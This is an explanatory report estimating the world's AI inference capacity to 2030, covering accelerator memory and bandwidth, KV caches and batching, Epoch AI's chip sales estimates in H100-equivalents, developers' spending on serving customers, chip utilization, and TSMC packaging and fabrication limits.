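# Growth of AI inference capacity to 2030 and what limits it

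## What is inference capacity, and why count it?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Training is a separate, earlier step that sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Both run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The fleet is all the accelerators installed and usable at a given date. Inference capacity is the rate at which the fleet can serve a given model at a given speed, with a given amount of text in each session.

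A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. But to answer a question or carry out a task, the model must be loaded into the memory of one or more accelerators, and each additional task takes up more of their memory and time. The size of the accelerator fleet therefore limits how many capable AI systems can work at once. How high that limit could rise by 2030 depends on the supply of memory, chip packaging, chip fabrication and electricity, and on customers willing to pay.

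People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI care about the limit on inference capacity because a dangerous ability matters more in a million running copies than in a hundred, and because copies that can do AI research might help build their successors faster. People who doubt that AI will suddenly run out of control often cite the same limit. Factories and power plants take years to build, so hardware could hold progress back even if software improves quickly. Governments can also count and restrict chips more easily than software. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules since, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. It is unclear how much the limit constrains AI at present. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests frontier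 AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research inside the developer Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in computing power, algorithms or data over the next twelve months, but had changed its view of those bottlenecks several times and thought it might be missing some.

### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator combines processor dies and memory in one package. The dies are rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. Manufacturers pattern them onto thin circular wafers and then cut them apart. The wafers are typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked vertically beside the dies, holds the model and feeds it to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the HBM stacks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company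 that fabricates most of the world's AI processors, also dominates packaging, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which estimates who uses these parts, identifies processor wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main bottlenecks on output, all scarce since 2023. Epoch AI allows about twelve weeks between when a die is made and when the finished chip is sold, and about eight weeks for packaging and memory, so at any moment some processors have left the factory but still lack the parts they need to work.

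Three properties of the finished chip matter for inference. Arithmetic speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is how fast the dies can multiply and add. Memory size, in gigabytes (GB), determines how much of a model and its working data fit on the chip. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast data can move from HBM to the dies.

If a model has one trillion parameters and each is stored in half a byte, its weights (the stored parameters) take up 500 GB. No common accelerator can hold that alone. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the memory figures below in *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and, for AMD's chip, in *AMD Instinct MI355X*. The last column divides 500 GB by each chip's memory and rounds up.

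| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 7 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 3 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2 |

### How a language model is served

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To answer a request, the accelerators first process the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. They then write the reply one token at a time, a stage called decode, in which each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

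For every token in a session, the model computes numbers called "keys" and "values" that it uses to process later tokens. These numbers don't change, so the server stores them in a KV cache. This saves the chips from reprocessing the whole session for each new token, but the cache takes up more memory as the text grows. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about one trillion parameters, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the cache at about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. At the same rate, a session of 128,000 tokens, the size of a long coding task, needs about 4.5 GB.

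Prefill is limited mainly by how fast a chip does arithmetic, and decode by how fast it fetches data from memory. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the chip research institute imec, explains the difference by how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it fetches. Prefill applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte. Decode has to fetch all the weights again for each token, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

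Operators reduce that waste by batching. They load one full set of the model's weights into memory, called a resident copy, and generate the next token for many sessions on each pass. The sessions share a single read of the weights, but each still has its own KV cache.

A server with eight B200 chips shows how much this gains. It has 1,440 GB of memory and can read 64 TB per second. Dividing the data that each step must read by that speed gives these figures for the 500 GB model:

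| Sessions in the batch | Tokens of text in each | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 500 GB | 7.8 ms | 128 | 128 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 528 GB | 8.3 ms | 121 | 12,100 |
| 100 | 128,000 | 948 GB | 14.8 ms | 68 | 6,750 |

A hundred short sessions running at once produce nearly a hundred times the output of one, because each runs only about 5% slower. When each session holds 128,000 tokens, total output drops by almost half and the caches begin to fill the memory. The 940 GB left after the weights fits more than 3,300 short caches but only about 200 long ones.

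These figures are upper bounds. They count only memory reads, at the chips' rated speed, and assume the model uses every parameter on every token. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so a lone session would read much less than 500 GB. Once a hundred or so sessions share the copy, together they use nearly all the parts and the saving disappears. Real servers also run well below their rated speeds. Epoch AI's own calculation best fit 111 benchmark runs when it assumed 30% of rated bandwidth and 65% of rated arithmetic speed.

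Larger batches eventually stop helping because each session also needs arithmetic, especially to process its prompt. Epoch AI calculated that on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips (B200s paired with Nvidia's general-purpose processors), arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 sessions when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, and about 130 sessions when they are 25,000 tokens long. Past that point, adding sessions only slows each of them down.

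An instance is one such session working on its own task. When an instance uses tools to finish a long task, it is also called an agent. One resident copy of the weights can run hundreds of instances, so counting the copies that fit into the fleet would badly understate how many AI systems can work at once.

Agents are the hardest case for memory because their sessions grow long. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain HBM and force operators to move KV caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. If a server discards a cache instead, it has to repeat the prefill. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran real coding sessions on an eight-chip server. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work was repetition, and adding shared storage for the caches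 multiplied output per chip-hour by 3.7. WEKA sells that kind of storage and had reason to choose a favourable case, but the memory arithmetic supports the direction of the result.

### A common unit for different chips

AI chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

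H100e measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has three-quarters more memory and reads it over 40% faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index, built for Epoch AI, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agents' work, although the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. H100e remains the best available measure of how much hardware exists, because sales data support it, but it is a poor guide to how many agents that hardware can run.

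Capacity also depends on how fast each user wants the answer. Nexithon Technologies cites results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer 72-chip rack. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 per second and waited up to about nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, and the total fell to about 800. Any figure for the number of instances therefore has to be given with a speed per user.

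### Chips sold, chips running and the power they draw

The fleet is a stock, and the chips sold each quarter are a flow into it. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing the total since 2022 to about 20 million. A phrase such as "AI chips in 2025" could mean either the year's sales or the total. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from the total, but the error is probably small for now, because it puts a typical lifespan at three to six years and recent sales make up most of the total.

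Some chips that have been sold are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but some of those still lack a building or a power connection. Chip counts can also mislead when they count dies instead of chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI reads this as 3 million chips, because each Blackwell package contains two dies and Huang had counted the dies.

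Power figures also depend on how much equipment they include. A chip's thermal design power is roughly the most power it can draw continuously, around 1,000 watts for a current accelerator. AMD's MI355X is rated at 1,400 watts, but SemiAnalysis estimates about 2,090 watts when its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling is included. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A million 1,000-watt chips would therefore draw one gigawatt and need a facility of about two gigawatts.

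### Ceilings and forecasts

Multiplying the number of chips by what each can serve gives the most work the hardware could do if every chip ran the same model without pause. A forecast of actual use must also account for the chips companies reserve for training, the spare chips they keep for busy hours, the many requests they serve with smaller models, and the possibility that customers may not want to buy everything the chips could produce.

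The gap between inference capacity and actual use can be wide. Epoch AI estimated a ceiling for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them served Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with short prompts, or about 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. That figure very likely includes prompts, and Epoch AI converts it to about 130 million generated tokens per second, under 1% of the short-prompt ceiling.

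Epoch AI estimates that heavy use by agents would require between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Apple or Meta. The same chips would struggle to supply that many tokens at the longest prompt lengths. The estimate rests on press reports about two unusually rich companies, so it shows what heavy use would require, not whether other firms will pay for it.

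The maximum number of instances a fleet can run also depends on the size of the model. Halving a model's parameters halves the weights that the chips must read for each step, so the same fleet can run more instances. If developers keep matching last year's abilities with smaller models, the number of instances at a given level of ability will grow faster than the hardware.

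## How much AI hardware is installed, and how fast is it growing?

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has disclosed much more about its sales than other chip designers have. The best public estimate of chip numbers is Epoch AI's sales database, which is based on revenue, prices and analysts' reports.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue that the company reports each quarter from AI computing products. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware sales, because a little comes from software and cloud services. It then splits the money between chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200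 in 2024. For the second quarter of that year, this gives about 650,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 550,000 to 760,000.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper but about 15% too low for Blackwell. Epoch AI has not determined why, but it may have set its Blackwell prices too high or attributed too much revenue to the older chips.

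For the other designers the evidence is thinner:

- Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It divides that by a price built up from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.
- For Amazon it relies mainly on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, along with evidence from large data centres.
- For Huawei it combines analysts' counts.
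- AMD and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publish enough for a revenue-based estimate.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Google's ranges can be wide, such as 216,000 to 535,000 units of one TPU model in the third quarter of 2024. Quarterly figures are smoother than real sales because Epoch AI spreads fiscal quarters evenly over calendar ones. Growth rates are more reliable than totals because an error of the same proportion each year cancels out.

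The last step converts chip counts to H100e, using weights that vary a lot between chips. Nvidia's H20, which it weakened to comply with US export rules, counts as about 0.15 H100e, so the estimated 325,000 sold in the last quarter of 2024 add only about 49,000 H100e to the total.

### The total in 2025 and 2026

In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's first published total, which was above 15 million H100e. The later figure of about 20 million for the end of 2025 is probably higher mainly because it covers more months. Nvidia's revenue data ran only to October when Epoch AI made the first estimate, and sales in the last quarter of 2025 were probably around 4.5 million H100e.

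Counts of individual chips fit the higher figure. Epoch AI estimated that there were 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, and that together they made up about 40% of the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, they total 8.5 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 21 million H100e. This check is only partly independent, because the higher figure and the chip counts both rest on Epoch AI's interpretation of Nvidia's sales.

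The total for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled during 2025, which means it rose from about 7 million H100e to 20 million. If sales grew steadily within the year, the stock was about 12 million in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that total arithmetic speed then grew 2.6 times in the twelve months to mid-2026, which gives about 31 million H100e. Adding sales at their recent growth rate to the 20 million at the end of 2025 gives 33 million for mid-2026. If sales have kept to that trend since, the total will be a little over 50 million at the end of 2026. All of these figures could be off by half in either direction.

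### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing capacity that look inconsistent. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Juniewicz and You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

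The 2.5 describes sales, and the other two describe everything sold so far. A simple example shows how they connect. Suppose that 2 million H100e exist at the start, that companies sell 5 million in the first year, and that sales then grow 2.5 times every year:

| Year | Sold in the year (million H100e) | Total at year end (million H100e) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 times |
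| 2 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 31.3 | 50.8 | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 78.1 | 128.9 | 2.5 times |

Sales grow at a constant rate, but the installed stock grows faster at first because it starts small compared with what companies add. As the stock builds up, its growth rate approaches that of sales. The first three years are close to what happened in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 3.3 figure is an average that includes the early years, when the stock was growing much faster than it is now.

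Sales also grew faster early on. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, they rose nearly sixfold, from about 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later. Part of the recorded early growth arises because Epoch AI's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Those three companies supplied a quarter of the recorded total in the first quarter of that year, so the 3.3 is probably a little higher than the real average.

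Sales growth is the most useful of the three for judging where the fleet is heading, because the total follows it with a delay. In the example, if sales stayed at 31.3 million after year 3, the total would still grow by 62% in year 4. A slowdown in chip production would therefore show up in sales well before it was obvious in the size of the fleet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

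### Capacity to run agents

H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, and agents depend heavily on both. Chips that share a large model exchange intermediate results for every token they generate, so slow links leave processors idle. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72 joined by fast links, so a single large model can run across the whole rack.

Agents also reuse far more of their text than chat users do. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test based on coding agents whose sessions run to a million tokens. The servers could reuse more than 95% of the prompt text from the KV cache. That leaves little prefill to do, so arithmetic speed matters less than having room for caches and reading them quickly. The same SemiAnalysis team says such long sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial inference servers.

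The Inference Performance Index (November 2026), which Li built for Epoch AI, takes both into account. Its unit is one Nvidia GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies. Li applied the index to the sales database in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) and estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

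The fleet's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. Capacity grew faster because newer chips with better memory and links made up more of the fleet, so each unit of arithmetic speed could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This gain may not last.

A rough calculation shows why. By the index's ratings, a GB300 does about ten times as much agent work per H100e as an H100 does (25 divided by 2.5). Suppose the fleet contains only GB300s and chips as good as the H100. If GB300s go from a quarter of the fleet's arithmetic to half, agent work per H100e rises from 3.25 to 5.5 times the H100's level, a 1.7-fold increase. Going from half to the whole fleet would raise it another 1.8 times. After that, capacity can grow only as fast as arithmetic until a better generation arrives. The real fleet is more mixed, since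 it includes GB200s, which have less memory than GB300s, and Google's TPUs, which have fast links of their own.

Li expects the pace to slow. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could produce another jump, but only if its memory and links improve faster than its arithmetic. The 4.6 figure also applies only to long agent sessions. Older chips compare better on short requests, so operators can keep using them for those.

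### What the totals leave out

When sales grow 2.5 times a year, recent sales make up a large part of the total, so many of the chips that designers have delivered may not be running yet. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, about a fifth of all the chips ever sold are still waiting. If they take six months, over a third are waiting, and about 20 million of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would be running.

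Epoch AI leaves retired chips in the total, but they inflate it much less. The chips Epoch AI recorded for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would have been only 8% lower.

Chip retirement will matter more if growth slows. If chips last three years and sales grow 2.5-fold a year, only about 6% of all chips ever sold have worn out. At 1.5-fold growth, the share would be about 30%. A forecast that ignores retirement therefore overestimates the installed fleet only slightly while sales grow quickly, but by much more once growth slows.

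The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, which together make most of the world's AI computing power. It excludes the chips in self-driving cars and gaming GPUs, although some people run AI models on gaming GPUs. Another way to track the fleet is to total its HBM bandwidth, but this leaves out chips from specialist designers such as Groq and Cerebras, which build memory directly into the processor and use no HBM. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Groq's chip a memory speed of 150 TB/s, none of which appears in an HBM total. Such chips probably add little to the world total today, but a count based on HBM would leave them out even if they became common.

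### Who makes the chips and where they go

Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the total in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, and Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest. In the third quarter of 2024, the latest full quarter in those estimates with a breakdown by maker available here, Nvidia had 61% of sales by computing power, Google 13%, AMD 12%, Amazon 10% and Huawei 3%.

Google's share has probably grown since. Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. If all designers sold 7 to 9 million H100e that quarter, as the trend implies, TPUs made up about 25% of the total. One quarter's doubling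 is weak evidence of the long-run growth rate, since shipments often jump when a new model reaches volume production. Anthropic and other outside customers also began buying TPUs in 2026, so a designer's share of sales does not show who controls the computing power.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which summarises its work on customs records and domestic production. If the same shares held at the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

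US export rules explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia designed for China made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal. The United States banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023. Nvidia began selling the H20 there in early 2024, and the United States banned that too in April 2025.

These shares show where chips are located, but companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet. Customs records would also miss smuggled chips. H100e probably understates how much inference China can run, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed much more than its memory.

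## How much of that hardware runs inference?

No one measures how much of the world's AI hardware runs inference. The same accelerator can both train models and answer customers' questions, so sales records don't show how it is used. Nvidia told investors in its latest annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had brought it a meaningful amount of revenue by renting chips from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia did not say what the chips were used for.

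Cloud companies publish little more. Google says about half of its machine learning computing power goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That half includes both the computing that runs Google's Gemini models for paying businesses and the chips that outside companies rent to run whatever they like.

AI developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The best public evidence is what a few of them spend on computing power to serve customers, compared with what they spend on research and development (R&D).

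### What developers spend on serving customers

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | Share spent on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
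| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Epoch AI compiled them. The OpenAI figures are less reliable. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. For 2025, the table subtracts the inference costs given by the investment research firm Sacra from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing.

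OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 point to a lower share. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends to deliver its products) was $7.5 billion, and that $10.6 billion of its R&D spending went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says Microsoft also received about 81% of the cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion. If all the money paid to Microsoft bought computing power, 36% of that money was spent on serving customers. Epoch AI assumed 40% in its study of whether AI companies could be profitable, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split as roughly even. A range of 36% to 52% covers all these estimates.

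These shares probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI used half of its own chips for serving, adding the full quarter would raise the share to 60%. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, so its figures already include them.

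The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus for its planned stock listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for computing, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for R&D, which must include other costs such as salaries because it exceeds the total for computing. The 27% is probably slightly too high for paying customers, because the $2.4 billion may also include costs other than chips. It could be too low for all users if Anthropic records free use elsewhere.

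Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over that year, but the share of its computing budget spent on serving customers fell from 44% to 27%. It spent about 88 cents on serving per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later, so it could put most of its new computing money into research. OpenAI may be moving the same way. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs in 2026, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing that year, which implies that inference would take 28% of the total. The two dollar figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things.

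### Why published "inference shares" disagree

Consultancies and market researchers sometimes publish a single inference share for the whole industry. Such a figure means little unless they say what it is a share of. Suppose a company uses 400 H100s to serve customers and 600 GB200s for research, and rents them for $2 and $4 an hour. Epoch AI puts the power draw per chip, including the rest of the server, at 1,275 watts for the H100 and 1,833 watts for the GB200. The company's inference share is then:

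- 40% of its chips
- 32% of its electricity, if all the chips run at full power
- 25% of its spending
- 21% of its H100e

All four are correct, but applying the 40% to a fleet measured in H100e would overstate inference nearly twofold. Spending is also an imperfect measure of hardware use, because prices vary. Sacra reports that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, around half of its total, and that money bought fewer chips per dollar than its long-term contracts do.

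Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which implies a serving cost of 56 cents per dollar of revenue. According to the half-year accounts, the cost was 15 cents, a margin of about 85%. An inference share calculated from PitchBook's estimate would have been several times too high.

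### Research also runs models

Accountants classify spending by purpose, and much of the computing they record as R&D consists of running models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make success more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. Denain and Wu describe this kind of training as inference-heavy and assume it uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed than other training.

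The final training runs that produce released models took an estimated 9.6% of R&D spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Three companies are a small sample, but the share was under a quarter at all of them, even though OpenAI spent over twenty times as much as either of the others.

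Researchers now also use AI agents for their own work, which is inference that serves no customer. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

No company has published how much of its R&D computing is inference in this broader sense. If a third of Anthropic's were, about 51% of its spending in early 2026 would have gone on running models, instead of 27%.

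### How much could switch to inference

The normal share reflects how owners use their chips today, but they could use far more of them for inference if they wanted to run as many copies of a model as possible. To move a server from research to inference, an operator stops the research job, copies the model's weights onto the server and adds it to the pool that receives requests. At 10 GB per second, copying 500 GB of weights takes less than a minute. Testing the software and rerouting traffic take longer, so the move would realistically take hours to days.

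In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 site in Memphis to Anthropic. The site holds about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Older chips with little memory would slow a wider switch to inference because they run large models badly. Companies also can't always reassign chips that a cloud partner controls. Distance matters less, because a delay of a tenth of a second to reach a distant data centre makes little difference to an agent that works for an hour. Perhaps 80% to 90% of running chips could serve large models within a few weeks, but this is an untested judgement.

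The main drawback of moving all research chips to inference is that research would stop, which a company would normally accept only for a short time. This matters less if the model can do research itself, because the extra copies would do the work the chips had been reserved for. At Anthropic's 27% inference share, the move would allow nearly four times as many copies.

### How busy the serving chips are

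Chips that a company has set aside for customers aren't busy all day, because demand rises and falls with working hours and the company needs enough chips for the peak. If demand climbs smoothly from a night-time low to a peak three times as high, average demand is two-thirds of the peak. Operators also keep spare servers for breakdowns and surges. If a quarter of the chips are spare, average use falls to 50%.

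A company can raise its average use considerably by filling the quiet hours with cheaper processing for customers who don't need an immediate answer, or with reinforcement learning. If this keeps average demand at 90% of the peak and only a tenth of the chips are spare, average use is about 80%. No large provider in these sources publishes its actual average use.

Agents also generate no tokens while they wait for a program to run or a website search to finish. The chips can work on other sessions, but a waiting agent's KV cache still takes up memory unless the server moves it elsewhere. The eight-chip server described earlier has room for about 200 caches of 128,000 tokens. If half of those agents are waiting for tools, only about 100 are generating text. Waiting therefore reduces the server's output but not the number of agents it can hold, so a count of running instances should include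 those that are waiting.

Research chips also have idle time. Denain and Wu mention waits between experiments, failed jobs and debugging. Larger blocks of chips can stand unused even in a shortage. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the capacity SpaceX leased to Anthropic had been dormant.

All of this is lost time, in addition to the gap between a chip's rated and real speed. Measured tokens per second already reflect that gap, so a calculation that starts from them should allow only for the lost time.

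### From the whole fleet to working capacity

The spending figures cover only a few developers, and most of the world's AI chips are used by others. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Between 12 million and 16 million H100e were running worldwide then, so these five developers had roughly 40% to 50% of the total.

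How much of the remaining hardware runs inference is mostly guesswork. Some of it belongs to smaller developers, which may use nearly all their computing for research as Z.ai does, and some to companies that mainly run models others have trained. It also includes the systems that choose adverts and posts, which used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025.

If the five labs use 27% to 50% of their chips to serve customers, and everyone else uses 30% to 70%, the fleet-wide share is about 30% to 60%. The lower half of that range fits the 2026 figures for the leading labs better. The table applies this range to the roughly 31 million H100e that companies had bought by mid-2026, with a six-month delay before chips start work in the low case and a three-month delay in the high case.

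| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by mid-2026 | 31 million H100e | 31 million H100e |
| Running | 20 million | 25 million |
| Assigned to serving customers | 6 million (30%) | 15 million (60%) |
| Busy at an average moment | 3 million (50%) | 12 million (80%) |

Between 10% and 40% of the chips sold are therefore serving users at an average moment. If owners switched 80% of running chips to inference in the low case and 90% in the high case, 16 million to 22.5 million H100e would be available for inference. At the same utilization rates, 8 million to 18 million of them would be busy.

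### How the share may change by 2030

Customer demand could raise inference's share of the hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. Anthropic has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it owes whether or not customers use its models, so it has a strong reason to sell the computing capacity it is committed to buying. Training needs may also grow more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could sustain their rapid expansion of reinforcement learning for only a year or two before running short of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

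Other trends would lower the share of hardware that runs inference. Epoch AI expects training runs to start growing quickly again, because developers have kept adding chips while the size of their runs has lagged. Serving may keep getting cheaper, as it did at Anthropic. The leading labs are also growing, and they currently spend most of their computing budgets on research. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, their share will double in about two and a half years. That would lower inference's share of the whole fleet unless they also devote more of their chips to customers.

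AI agents doing research would raise the amount of inference while lowering the share that serves customers. A reasonable range for the share of chips serving customers in 2030 is about 30% to 70%. The share running models for any purpose will be higher, and could be much higher if agents take over most research.

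## Can chip packaging and chip fabrication expand fast enough?

The size of the fleet in 2030 depends heavily on how many accelerators TSMC can fabricate and package. Packaging limited output in late 2024, but TSMC has expanded it quickly since, and by 2030 processor wafers are more likely than packaging to be the limit.

### From blank wafer to server

A chip factory, or fab, builds a processor layer by layer, using light to print each layer's pattern onto the wafer. TSMC names its manufacturing generations 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. These labels no longer match any physical dimension, but a smaller number means denser circuits. Processing an advanced wafer typically takes about three months.

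The fab then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. Meanwhile, the memory makers build the HBM stacks, which have to arrive before packaging can start. In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. When a package fails, TSMC has to scrap the die and the expensive memory with it, but failures are now rare. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports yields that imply fewer than one package in fifty is lost.

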